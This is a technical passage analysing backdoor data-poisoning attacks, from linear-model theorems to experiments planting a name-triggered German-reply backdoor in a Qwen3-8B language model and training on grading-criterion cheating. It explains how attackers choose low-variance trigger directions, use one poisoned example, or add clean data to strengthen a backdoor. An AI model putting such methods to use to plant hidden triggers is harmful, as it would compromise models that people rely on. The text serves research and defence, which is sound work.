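Some settings gave high accuracy on clean images and a low attack success rate. For support-vector machines with a nonlinear kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, the best settings combined strong regularisation with a smoother kernel. Larger or more visible triggers left fewer such settings. Cinà and colleagues recommend regularising as much as possible and accepting a small loss of accuracy. Their evidence for linear classifiers is less clear, because one passage places the robust settings at low regularisation, which contradicts their learning curves and general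 conclusion.

They also fine-tuned deep networks on ten classes of photographs. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate for ResNet-18, a common image network, was 41.6% after 10 passes through the data and 52.6% after 50. With 15% poisoned, it was 88.0% and 88.9%. Clean accuracy stayed between 95.7% and 97.4%. The larger ResNet-50 was more vulnerable at both poison fractions. As in the small model, more poison made the attack succeed more often, but these experiments do not test whether the networks add up features in the same way.

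### A warning sign in the training loss

A defender can also cap the length of the weight vector. Let γ be the largest distance from the boundary that a linear classifier can guarantee for all clean data. The shortest weight vector that gives every clean example a score margin of 1 then has length 1/γ. Manoj and Blum prove that if the trigger patch is no longer than γ, and the training set contains enough clean and poisoned examples, no weight vector of length 1/γ or less gives every training example a score margin of 1.

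The proof assumes that such a vector exists. With enough training examples, it would also fit most new inputs, both with and without the patch. Some source-class input would then score −1 or lower without the patch and +1 or higher with it, so the patch would raise the score by at least 2. But a patch can raise a score by at most its length times the length of the weight vector, so the vector's length would have to be at least 2 divided by the patch length. For a patch no longer than γ, that is at least twice the limit of 1/γ. The same argument covers every patch shorter than 2γ.

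In the small model, γ is √k, and the trigger weight of 2/τ is exactly the minimum length in the proof. The trigger is at right angles to the natural features, so the full weight vector has length √(1/k + 4/τ²), which exceeds the limit of 1/√k however strong the trigger is. A weight vector within the limit could fit a patch of length 2γ only if the patch pointed along the natural features, and such a patch would turn a source-class example into a target-class one.

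A defender who knows γ can therefore treat leftover training loss as a warning of poison. But estimating γ requires trustworthy data, and the theorem assumes that a linear classifier can separate the clean classes perfectly. On noisier data, some loss would remain even without poison. A strong trigger would also leave little loss. With 25 features and a trigger of strength 5, fitting all the training data requires a weight vector 2.24 times as long as the limit. With a trigger of strength 50, the vector needs to be only 2% longer than the limit, so the margins would fall only slightly short.

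The theorem also does not prove that the trained model resists the trigger. Since predictions depend only on the weight vector's direction, scaling the solution s = 1, t = 2/τ down to the permitted length preserves its backdoor and leaves the breaking strength at τ/2. Whether training produces such a vector depends on the loss and the amount of poison. If training minimises the hinge loss within the limit, and the trigger's length is γ, the trigger at its training strength outweighs the natural features once there are more than half as many poisoned examples as clean ones. With less poison, the natural features outweigh the trigger, but this result comes from solving the small model, not from the theorem.

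### Relying on a shortcut that training does not need

Mislabelled poison contradicts the natural features, so a linear model cannot fit it without using the trigger. Maximum-margin training can also rely on an unreliable feature when a reliable one would be enough. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show this with inputs of the form

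x = [Bz, y, δ].

Here y is the true label, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The "shortcut" z equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise, and B > 1 makes the shortcut large. The remaining d − 2 dimensions contain random noise, δ. A weight of 1 on the second coordinate classifies every example correctly.

A logistic regression model trained on 1,000 examples with ρ = 0.9, B = 10 and d = 300 was 100% accurate on the training set. It was less than 40% accurate on a test set with ρ = 0.1, where the shortcut usually pointed the wrong way.

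The shortcut needs a weight of only 1/B to supply a margin of 1. On its own, it misclassifies the leftover examples, where z disagrees with y, but the model can memorise these through their noise. In many dimensions, the noise in one example is nearly at right angles to the noise in the others, so a small weight along it corrects that example and barely affects the rest. With ℓ leftover examples, the weight vector for this solution has a squared length of about 1/B² + 4ℓ/d, compared with 1 when using only the reliable feature.

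Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut contributes more to the score than the reliable feature, Bw_z > w_y, when the training set is large enough and

ℓ < n/10, d ≥ c₁ℓ log(3n) and B > c₂√(d/ℓ),

where n is the number of training examples and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The result holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n). It implies that the model is right on at most half of new leftover examples. It can apply even when there are more training examples than dimensions, so the problem does not require an oversized model. The proof's value for c₁ is very large, though, so the experiment with 300 dimensions falls outside the range that the theorem covers.

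Regularisation was a poor remedy here. In a version with 800 dimensions, a tiny penalty on squared length raised test accuracy to about 50%, but heavier penalties lowered it below its level with no penalty. The earlier calculation suggests why. Under very strong regularisation, a feature's contribution is proportional to the square of its size multiplied by how much more often it agrees with the label than disagrees. This gives 10² × 0.8 = 80 for the shortcut, compared with 1 for the reliable feature. A trigger in a few poisoned examples is large but rare, so a strong penalty can suppress it.

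Puli and colleagues' own remedy is to make all the margins equal. Maximum-margin training requires each margin to be at least 1 but lets some be much larger. If the margins must be equal and there are more examples than dimensions, the only solution in their model puts all the weight on the reliable feature. Any weight on the shortcut would raise the margins where it agrees with the label and lower them where it does not, and the noise cannot offset this difference on every example.

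They tested four losses that discourage overly large margins, one of which adds a penalty on the squared score. On three standard datasets with known shortcuts, they measured accuracy on the worst-classified group of examples, averaged over two runs. For bird photographs, where the background is the shortcut, this accuracy rose from 70.8% with ordinary training to 75.9–80.5% with these losses. For classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, it rose from 72.8% to 79.4–82.8%, although the two ordinary runs differed widely. For detecting toxic online comments, it rose from 60.1% to 67.8–69.9%.

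Requiring equal margins would not remove the backdoor from the small model. Its maximum-margin solution already gives every clean and poisoned example a margin of exactly 1, so the requirement leaves the breaking strength at τ/2.

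## When natural features take the credit and the trigger weight stays small

With mislabelled poison, a linear model has to use the trigger, because the natural features in the poisoned examples all point to the other class. When the poison is correctly labelled, the natural features already lead to the right label, so training can leave the trigger weight t at or near zero. Whether t stays there when the training data change depends on whether the natural features explain the labels or only happened to accompany them.

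### Poison that keeps some of its natural evidence

As before, k natural features equal −1 in every clean source-class example and +1 in every clean target-class example, and s is the sum of their weights. The poisoned examples carry the label +1 and a trigger of strength τ. Their natural features now have the value r. An untouched picture of the target class has r = 1, a picture with no natural evidence left has r = 0, and mislabelled poison has r = −1. The score of a poisoned example is rs + τt. Without a bias term, maximum-margin training minimises

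s²/k + t²

subject to s ≥ 1 and rs + τt ≥ 1.

When r = 1, any weights that fit the clean examples also fit the poisoned examples. The solution is s = 1 and t = 0, so the trigger has no effect at any strength.

When r is below 1, the natural features leave a poisoned example short of the required margin. With s = 1, the trigger has to supply the missing 1 − r, so t = (1 − r)/τ. Training could also make up part of the shortfall by raising s. A small increase ε adds 2ε/k to the squared length and lets t fall by rε/τ, which saves 2r(1 − r)ε/τ². The increase does not pay if

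r(1 − r)k ≤ τ².

In that case s stays at 1, and the breaking strength is τ/(1 − r) for any number of features. For r = −1 it is τ/2, the value for mislabelled poison.

If r(1 − r)k is greater than τ², training does raise s, and the solution is

s = rk/(τ² + r²k) and t = τ/(τ² + r²k).

The breaking strength is now rk/τ, so doubling the number of natural features doubles it. The features help here because they also support the label on the poisoned examples, so training can increase their weights instead of the trigger's. But r(1 − r) is at most 1/4, so this requires more than 4τ² features, which is more than 100 for a trigger of strength 5.

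The table gives the results for k = 10 and τ = 1. The last column is for a model with an unpenalized bias.

| r | Poisoned examples | Trigger weight t | Breaking strength | Breaking strength with a bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | mislabelled | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | natural evidence erased | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | half the evidence left | 0.29 | 5 | 11.75 |
| 1 | evidence intact | 0 | no limit | no limit |

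A bias changes the middle rows because it can contribute part of the target score. If blank pictures carry the target label, the model can learn to predict "target" when there is little evidence, so it needs less weight on the trigger. A bias doesn't help with mislabelled poison, because each unit of bias towards the target class forces s up by one unit to keep the clean source-class examples correct, and the larger s cancels the gain on the poison.

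Without a bias, a trigger at its training strength succeeds only if r is below zero. With a bias and the numbers in the table, r must be below about −0.68. An attacker who wants a reliable backdoor therefore needs poison whose natural features point to the wrong class, and erasing those features may not be enough.

### Weakening the natural features by hand

The case r = 1 was a practical obstacle for Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. They wanted poisoned images that would pass human inspection, and mislabelled images do not. To show this, they trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a CIFAR-10 training set by loss. Of the 50,000 images in the set, 100 were mislabelled poison. About 20 of these were among the 300 images with the highest loss, where a person would quickly notice the wrong labels.

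They first tried taking the poisoned images from the target class, adding a black-and-white 3-by-3 pattern to the corner and keeping the true labels. Even when they poisoned 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. With mislabelled images, about 75 were enough for a very effective attack.

Turner and colleagues then made the poisoned images harder to classify before adding the trigger. One method used a generative adversarial network, which produces an image from a short list of numbers. They found one list that reproduced the target-class image and another that reproduced an image from a different class, then generated a new image from a list between the two. The other method changed the pixels directly to increase the loss of a separately trained classifier as much as possible. They limited the change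 to a Euclidean length of 300, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is a change of about 5 per value. Every image they inspected still matched its label.

The attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes with 75 images altered by the second method (1.5% of the target class). Attacks with fewer than 300 unaltered images had been ineffective. Clean accuracy changed visibly only when the attack used the entire target class. A network trained with the trigger on all 5,000 images of a class misclassified that whole class when the trigger was missing.

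The training losses show that the network relied on the trigger to classify the altered images. It fitted these images with the trigger about as well as it fitted clean images, and often better. Without the trigger, the loss on the same images stayed high throughout training, and the network misclassified them. To a person, these images still showed the target class, but in the small model's terms their r was below zero because the features the network used pointed away from that class.

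The pixel method also worked better than the generated images, particularly for large changes. Turner and colleagues suggest that the generated images were blurry and had few clear features of any class, so a weak association with the trigger was enough to fit them. The pixel changes added features of a wrong class, which the trigger had to outweigh. In the small model, the generated images correspond to r near 0 and the pixel changes to r well below 0. A test with random noise supported this explanation. A little noise in the poisoned images usually strengthened the attack, while a lot of noise, which destroys all the features, made it ineffective.

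An attacker can also compensate for a small t by strengthening the trigger at test time. In another experiment, the poisoned images had a fainter trigger, which changed pixel values by 16 instead of setting them to black or white. Wherever this faint trigger succeeded on more than 20% of test images, the full-strength pattern, which is up to 16 times as strong, succeeded on essentially all of them. In the small model with s = 1, a trigger at 16 times its training strength outweighs the natural features whenever r is below 0.94. Even poisoned images that keep most of their natural evidence can therefore leave a usable backdoor if nothing limits the trigger's strength at test time.

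Real images of one class differ in how much evidence they contain, so an attacker may not need to alter them. If r varies and s = 1, the poisoned example with the smallest r determines the trigger weight in maximum-margin training. With regularisation, the attacker needs several such examples. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) sorts the images of the target class by how hard they are for a classifier and reports a higher attack success rate when the hard ones carry the trigger. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) starts from the same problem in text, where a model learns to rely only weakly on the trigger if the sentence already fits its label.

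*Checkerboard* (2026) offers a simpler attack. It computes its trigger from a formula, without training a model or looking at any data, and outperforms earlier correctly labelled attacks with the same kind of limit on the size of the change. The small model allows for this result, because a network may respond much more strongly to one pattern than to another of the same size. A stronger response means a larger τ, and when training raises s above 1, the breaking strength rk/τ falls as τ grows.

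### Gradient starvation

Training that stops before it reaches the maximum-margin solution also keeps the trigger weight small. With the logistic loss, an example with score margin m pulls on the weights with a force proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), which fades as the margin grows. Suppose that r = 1, that all the weights start at zero, and that a share p of the whole training set is poisoned. The clean examples have margin s and the poisoned ones s + τt. All of them pull on the natural weights, but only the poisoned ones pull on t, and never harder than the clean ones. In every step of gradient descent, t therefore grows by at most pτ/k times as much as s, and the breaking strength is always at least

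k/(pτ).

For k = 10, τ = 1 and poison in a quarter of the target class (p = 1/8 with two equal classes), that is 80. As training continues, the poisoned examples lose influence faster than the clean ones. The trigger weight then grows only logarithmically in s, and the breaking strength keeps rising.

This effect is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates it with a small network of 500 hidden units that separates two curved bands of points. The network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates when the bands overlap horizontally. If a slight shift lets a straight line separate them, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary runs very close to the points. Longer training, weight penalties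 and a different optimiser did not change this.

*Gradient Starvation* formally defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the trained model's response to the second. It proves that, in a linearised network with a penalty on the weights, the stronger of two features that partly occur together starves the weaker. When poisoned examples are correctly labelled, the trigger is usually the weaker feature, so starvation protects the model from the backdoor.

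A remedy for starvation can remove that protection. *Gradient Starvation* proposes "spectral decoupling", which penalises the squared scores instead of the squared weights, much like one of the losses that Puli and colleagues used against shortcuts. In the small model, this penalty makes all the margins equal, so rs + τt = s, and the breaking strength is τ/(1 − r) for every r below 1. With k = 10, τ = 1 and r = 0.5, the penalty lowers the breaking strength from 5 to 2, because training no longer makes up the shortfall by strengthening the natural features. When the poisoned examples keep their natural features intact (r = 1), the trigger weight remains zero.

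### Clean data that strengthen a backdoor

In all these cases, the natural features were reliable evidence for the target class. Natural features can also receive undeserved credit simply because they were present in every poisoned example. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) summarise experiments of this kind in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, and *Homeopathic Learning* describes them in full.

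The main experiment used two copies of Qwen3-8B, a language model with downloadable weights, as teacher and student. The teacher was instructed to answer only in German. It continued 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and a filter removed every reply that was not a plain list, so the training data contained no German. Earlier work had shown that a teacher can pass a habit to a student through such unrelated data if both start from the same weights, an effect called subliminal learning.

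A student trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German, even when the user was called Michael. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. With these added, the student answered 72.0% of ordinary questions from Michael in German, and none from anyone else. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for just as many steps still gave 0%, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones gave at most 4%, so extra training time does not explain the rise.

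People usually expect clean data to weaken poison or make little difference. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could be enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the amount of training data.

### A regression with two features

*Homeopathic Learning* explains the result with ridge regression, which is least-squares fitting with a penalty on squared coefficients. The regression predicts how strongly a training response shows the trait, which here is a tendency towards German. Its two features represent the task of continuing a list of numbers and the trigger name.

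| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n_p, n_c | the numbers of poisoned and clean examples |
| θ | the average amount of the trait in a poisoned response (in a clean one it is 0) |
| B, T | the amounts that the fitted model attributes to the task and to the trigger in a poisoned example |
| q | how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical) |
| a, c | the penalties on B² and T² |

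Apart from noise that averages out, the regression minimises

n_p(θ − B − T)² + q·n_c·B² + aB² + cT².

The first term measures the misfit on the poisoned examples, and the second measures it on the clean ones. The clean examples contain the task but not the trait, so any credit given to the task counts as an error there. The penalties a and c equal the regularisation strength divided by the squared size of each feature. A large feature needs only a small coefficient to contribute a given amount, so its penalty is smaller. The task shapes the whole prompt and reply, while the trigger is a single name, so a is much smaller than c.

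At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to B and T are zero, which gives

(a + q·n_c)B = cT = n_p(θ − B − T).

The first equality says how the two features share the credit: T/B = (a + q·n_c)/c. Solving for T and dividing by θ gives the fraction of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger,

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Ordinary chat questions contain no number task, so only the trigger's part can affect the answers, and the trait should appear more often as L rises.

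If q = 1 and a and c have the illustrative values 50 and 1,500, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03, and the task receives thirty times as much credit as the trigger. Adding 100,000 clean examples to the same 5,000 poisoned examples shrinks the last term in the denominator from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 0.76. Most of that rise comes from the first 5,000 clean examples, which bring L to 0.63. In the k-feature model, the clean lists lower r for the poisoned lists from nearly 1 to nearly 0, because they show that the task is not evidence for German.

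L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) however much clean data is added, so the formula also implies that the backdoor stays weak when there is too little poison. With 100,000 clean lists and the same constants, the regression compares with the measured replies to Michael as follows.

| Poisoned examples | L | German replies |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.21 | 0% |
| 500 | 0.25 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 0.30 | 32.7% |
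| 1,500 | 0.50 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.76 | 72.0% |

The order is right, but the replies change much more abruptly than L does, so there must be another step, something like a threshold, between the credit and the behaviour.

The choice of clean data matters as the formula predicts. When general instructions replaced all the clean lists, which makes q close to zero, the student never answered in German. Removing the names from all the examples also gave 0% German answers in each of nine settings.

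For a training set of fixed size, the best poison fraction should be √q/(1 + √q), which is one half for q = 1. With 30,000 examples, the rate of German replies peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the whole set was poisoned, and a second set of runs peaked at 35%. A peak at 30% corresponds to a q of about 0.18, although both kinds of prompt came from the same templates. The regression therefore predicts a rise and a fall, but puts the peak at too high a poison fraction unless q is surprisingly small.

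Measurements inside two students agree with the explanation fairly well. Clarke and colleagues found the direction in which an instruction to answer in German shifts the original model's activations near the end of the network, a shift of length 736. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, activations moved 100 units along this direction for Michael and 51 for other names, so the shift was small with or without the trigger. In a student trained on the mixture, they moved 600 units for Michael and only about 30 for other names.

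### The same effect in a digit classifier

The effect can occur without subliminal learning. In *Homeopathic Learning*, a small network first learned to classify all ten MNIST digits. Its further training included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the bottom-right corner and the label 7, along with 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The 7 labels are wrong, but the network can predict them from the digits' shapes alone, without the patch, because every 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 in this training set is labelled 7.

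The network mostly learned that rule. It classified 83.5% of the test digits 0 to 4 as 7 even without a patch. When Clarke and colleagues put the patch on test digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never been poisoned, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set raised this to 60.5%, while adding the same number of digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered it to 6.2%. The clean digits 0 to 4 contradict the rule about shapes, which leaves the patch as the only explanation for the label 7. All these runs used the same number of training steps, so with the extra digits 0 to 4 the network trained on each poisoned image about 8 times instead of 38, yet it learned a stronger backdoor.

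Mislabelled poison effectively has a positive r when the training set contains no clean source-class examples. The k-feature model sets r = −1 for mislabelled examples because it assumes that those clean examples are present. Without them, nothing in the training data contradicts the label, and the natural features can account for it just as they do for correctly labelled poison.

The clean data also had two distinct effects in the experiment. On the digits 0 to 4, the patch almost always produced a 7 with or without the clean data, which only stopped the network from answering 7 when the patch was missing. On the other digits, the clean data created most of the backdoor.

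The Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, from 1972, describes a similar effect in animals. A cue that already predicts an outcome prevents a second cue from becoming associated with that outcome. If the first cue then appears without the outcome, its association weakens and the second cue's association can strengthen. *Homeopathic Learning* compares its clean examples to these trials without the outcome.

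### Where the regression fails

Large amounts of poison can work without clean data, although in the regression L stays below a/(a + c), about 0.03, however many poisoned examples there are. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller language model, never answered Michael in German after training on 15,000 poisoned lists alone. With 50,000 lists, its highest rate during training averaged 26%, and with 200,000 it was 100%. Qwen3-8B also learned the habit from 30,000 poisoned lists alone if the name Michael was added to the prompts only after the teacher had written its replies. Nothing in the regression distinguishes these lists from the others.

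The regression makes the opposite error when the poison fraction is very small. It ignores the fact that language models train on small batches. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 128, two runs with 25,000 clean lists reached 10% and 24%, while two with 200,000 clean lists reached only 0% and 2%, even though L rises slightly. With 200,000 clean lists, only about one batch in three contained a poisoned example.

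The choice of optimiser also affects Gemma's results, whereas the regression has the same solution whichever algorithm finds it. On a mixture of 15,000 poisoned and 15,000 clean lists, Gemma reached between 88% and 98% with AdamW, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. With plain gradient descent on random batches, it stayed at 0% at all three learning rates that Clarke and colleagues tried. The gradient descent runs may have trained too little, which would also fit the slow growth of starved features. The regression is best read as an account of which data favour the trigger, and it does not predict how often a given model will show the backdoor.

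### Two reasons for a small trigger weight

A defender who measures a small t cannot tell from that alone how long it will stay small. In the first experiment of Turner and colleagues, the natural features did identify the class, and more clean images of that class would have confirmed this. In the German experiment, the poisoned data were ambiguous, and new clean data made the model rely less on the task and more on the trigger. Finding no backdoor in a model trained only on a suspicious dataset is therefore weak evidence that the dataset is safe to mix with others.

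The ambiguity can also arise from a safety measure. Inoculation prompting takes training examples that show a bad behaviour and adds an instruction asking for it, so that the model connects the behaviour with the instruction and does not adopt it generally. *Homeopathic Learning* trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a grading criterion, with an instruction to do nothing except pass the grading. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the training set was honest answers under an ordinary instruction, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation instruction but did not rise under the ordinary one.

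Clean data have the opposite effect if they contain the trigger. Suppose we replace a fraction f of the responses that accompany the trigger in the regression with clean ones. The average amount of the trait in examples with the trigger falls from θ to (1 − f)θ and everything else stays the same, so the trigger's share of the original trait falls to (1 − f)L.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues tried this with inoculation prompts in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026). They used five settings, including one where a model should learn French without learning to write in capitals. In each setting, they replaced 5%, 25% or 50% of the responses under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The prompt then produced the unwanted behaviour less often in every setting, though replacing more responses did not always reduce it further. Ordinary prompts produced it about as rarely as before.

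## Directions that natural data leave unused

In the models of poisoned training so far, the trigger coordinate is zero in every clean example, which helps the attacker. A clean example then has the same score, and so the same loss, whatever the trigger weight t is. Clean data therefore do nothing to keep t small, and only the poisoned examples and the regularisation penalty determine it.

If clean inputs vary along that direction, a large t adds noise to their scores, so training favors a smaller t. Two triggers of the same length can therefore need very different amounts of poison. Some real datasets barely vary along certain directions. In images of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are nearly always black, so clean images barely constrain the weight on a white square in the corner.

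### When the data lie in a subspace

Manoj and Blum study a two-class problem in which the learner's available classifiers include the true one, which labels every input correctly. The learner picks any available classifier with the fewest errors on the training set. The attacker knows the true classifier and the data distribution, and chooses a target class and a patch that doesn't change the true class of natural inputs. The attacker then applies the patch to q randomly drawn examples from the other class, relabels them as the target class, and adds them to the clean data.

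The attack succeeds if two conditions hold for any number of clean examples. Some available classifier must fit the whole training set without error. The learner's classifier must also, with probability at least 1 − δ, assign at least a fraction 1 − ε of patched source-class inputs to the target class.

Suppose that inputs have d coordinates but the clean data lie in a subspace with only s dimensions. Any patch at right angles to this subspace then gives a successful attack on a linear classifier, provided that the number of poisoned examples, q, is at least of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε. This minimum does not depend on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned examples can be a tiny share of a large training set.

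Let M be the largest absolute score that the true classifier gives to a clean training example, and let τ be the length of the patch. The proof constructs a backdoored classifier by adding a weight of 2M/τ along the patch direction. This changes no clean score and raises the score of every patched source-class example from at least −M to at least M. When M = 1, the added weight is the trigger weight 2/τ from maximum-margin training. An error-free classifier therefore exists. By a standard result in learning theory, any classifier that fits enough random poisoned examples without error also correctly classifies nearly all new ones.

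The attacker does not even need to know the subspace. A random direction in d dimensions has only about √(s/d) of its length inside it, which is 0.057 for s = 10 and the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. That component cannot change the true class of a natural input if it is shorter than γ, the distance between the clean data and the true boundary. Manoj and Blum prove that a random patch of length one works with high probability once d is at least of order

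s log(s/δ)/γ².

The theorem does not specify the constant, so it does not show whether a particular dataset has enough spare dimensions. It also assumes that the learner fits all the training data if it can, but a strongly regularised learner can leave a few poisoned examples unfitted.

### One poisoned example

Manoj and Blum's count of poisoned examples has to be large enough for every classifier that fits the data. Peinemann and colleagues consider one learning algorithm, a linear classifier trained with the regularised hinge loss, and need only one poisoned example. Their attacker sees no training data but knows the algorithm, the number of examples n, the regularisation constant C, a limit R on the length of clean inputs, and a limit B on the size of the classifier's scores.

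The poisoned example is a bare trigger, a vector of length τ with the label +1 and no natural features. If clean data do not use its direction, the training objective splits into two separate parts:

[½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the clean hinge losses)] + [½t² + C × max(0, 1 − τt)].

The first part is the objective for clean training, so the natural weights, and therefore all the scores on clean inputs, are exactly the same as they would be without the poison. This is Peinemann and colleagues' guarantee for clean accuracy. In the earlier small model, the objective did not split this way because the poisoned examples kept their source-class features and so affected the natural weights too.

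The second part is smallest when t is the lesser of Cτ and 1/τ. The value Cτ is the hinge-loss bound t ≤ Cqτ for one poisoned example. The poisoned example's score, τt, reaches 1 when τ = 1/√C, the length that Peinemann and colleagues require. At test time the attacker adds B times the poisoned vector to an input. This raises the score by at least B, enough to cancel any negative score the classifier can give.

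An attacker who knows no unused direction can pick one at random. Let u be the largest absolute cosine of the angle between the poisoned vector and any clean training example. The required length is then

τ > ½(nuR + √(n²u²R² + 4/C)),

which reduces to 1/√C when u = 0. The bound allows for the worst case, in which every clean example opposes the poison as strongly as it can. With 1,000 training examples and u = 0.1, it demands a poisoned example more than 100 times as long as the limit on clean inputs.

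Much shorter ones worked in practice. Peinemann and colleagues tested five classification datasets and two regression datasets, with C = 1 for the linear models. One poisoned example made the classifiers assign every triggered test input to the target class. Nonlinear networks with three or five hidden layers gave the same result. Performance on clean data fell modestly in some cases. To test the guarantee separately, the researchers added a coordinate that was zero in all the clean data and placed the poison along it. On 100 clean test inputs, the poisoned and clean linear models gave the same predictions to two decimal places.

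For spam emails, the poisoned example and the test trigger were both within the range of lengths in the clean data. For CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was also within that range, but the test trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image, which is too large to produce with a sticker. Peinemann and colleagues did not study detection, but a training example that lies entirely along an otherwise constant coordinate would probably be easy to find.

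### Memorisation capacity

How many backdoors can a model hold at once? The answer depends on Manoj and Blum's memorisation capacity, the number of irrelevant sets that the available classifiers can label freely. Take inputs with three coordinates, where clean examples are (−1, 0, 0) for the source class and (1, 0, 0) for the target class. Define two irrelevant sets, the first containing (−1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the second containing (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The weight vector

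(1, 2b₁, 2b₂)

gives the first set the label b₁ and the second set the label b₂, for any choice of +1 and −1, and always classifies the clean examples correctly. The capacity is therefore at least 2. An attacker could plant one trigger that turns the source class into the target class and another that does the reverse.

In general, linear classifiers on data in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space have a capacity of at least d − s. Manoj and Blum prove that a capacity of k, counted over sets of patched inputs, allows k simultaneous backdoors. If the capacity is zero, no attack can succeed by their definition.

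Linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin have zero capacity when the clean data fill a convex region of the whole space, such as a solid ball. Two different boundaries through the ball give different labels to a wedge with positive volume. Some clean data fall in that wedge, so a classifier with no clean errors must have the true boundary and cannot be adjusted to fit a trigger.

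Natural data that fill the input space do not protect a more flexible model. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label changes once along this line. A learner whose classifiers can change their answer up to five times has a capacity of at least 2, because it can mislabel two isolated points, using two extra changes for each. A clean input has zero probability of landing exactly on either point.

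Zero capacity also gives only limited protection, because it rules out only backdoors that don't reduce clean accuracy. In the earlier example of a tilted boundary, a large tilt along a little-used direction changed very few clean classifications, so a trigger along such a direction can succeed while causing only a few clean errors.

### Two coordinates with different amounts of variation

A model with one natural coordinate and one trigger coordinate shows how the variation matters. The natural coordinate averages −m in the source class and +m in the target class, with noise of standard deviation s_x. In clean examples, the trigger coordinate averages zero, with independent noise of standard deviation s_v. A fraction p of the whole training set is mislabelled poison, in which the natural coordinate averages −m, the trigger coordinate averages τ and the label is +1. The weight on the natural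 coordinate is w.

Training minimises the average of ½(1 − score margin)² plus the penalty (λ/2)(w² + t²). Setting the derivatives with respect to w and t to zero gives

(m² + s_x² + λ)w − pmτt = (1 − 2p)m

and

(pτ² + s_v² + λ)t − pmτw = pτ.

The second equation rearranges to

t = pτ(1 + mw)/(pτ² + s_v² + λ).

The variance s_v² appears beside λ, so natural variation along the trigger direction acts as an extra penalty on the trigger weight. Solving both equations gives the breaking strength for the average source-class input:

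mw/t = m²[(1 − 2p)(s_v² + λ) + p(1 − p)τ²] / (pτ[s_x² + λ + 2(1 − p)m²]).

This rises linearly with s_v², so the lowest-variance direction is best for the attacker if the other quantities stay the same. The next table uses m = 1, s_x = 0.5, p = 0.05, λ = 0 and a trigger strength of 1 in both training and testing.

| Standard deviation s_v | Trigger weight t | Breaking strength, average input | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
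|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.79 | 0.44 | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 95.4% | 96.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 52.6% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 2.53 | 13.0% | 96.9% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 8.81 | 4.2% | 97.4% |

With the same trigger in the same share of the data, the attack almost always works when the trigger lies along the unused direction and almost never works when s_v is 1. A trigger along the unused direction leaves clean accuracy equal to that of an unpoisoned model. Clean accuracy is lowest in the middle of the table, where the trigger weight is still fairly large and clean inputs vary enough along the trigger direction for that weight to disturb their scores.

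### Evidence that low-variance triggers do the most damage

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion for a broader range of learning algorithms. Their attacker shifts randomly chosen examples by a fixed vector and gives them all the target label. They call an attack successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs both shrink as fast as a clean model's errors on clean inputs.

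The explanation for a flexible model differs somewhat from the one for a weighted sum. A flexible model can give triggered examples their own label if they lie far from the clean ones, so the best direction for a trigger is the one along which the density of clean data falls fastest. For normally distributed data, this is the direction of lowest variance.

Even there, the squared length of the trigger must grow in proportion to ln n, where n is the training set size. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles ln n, so the trigger must be about 1.4 times as long. Along a direction with no variation, a trigger of any length succeeds once n is large enough. This is consistent with Peinemann and colleagues' minimum of 1/√C for one poisoned example, because Wang and colleagues keep the poison fraction fixed, so the number of poisoned examples grows with n.

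Wang and colleagues also ran a simulation in two dimensions, with class averages at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and variances of 3 and 0.5. The model made the fewest errors on triggered inputs when the trigger pointed along the low-variance axis. But that axis is also perpendicular to the line between the class averages, so the simulation cannot show whether the result comes from the low variance or from the trigger's direction relative to the classes.

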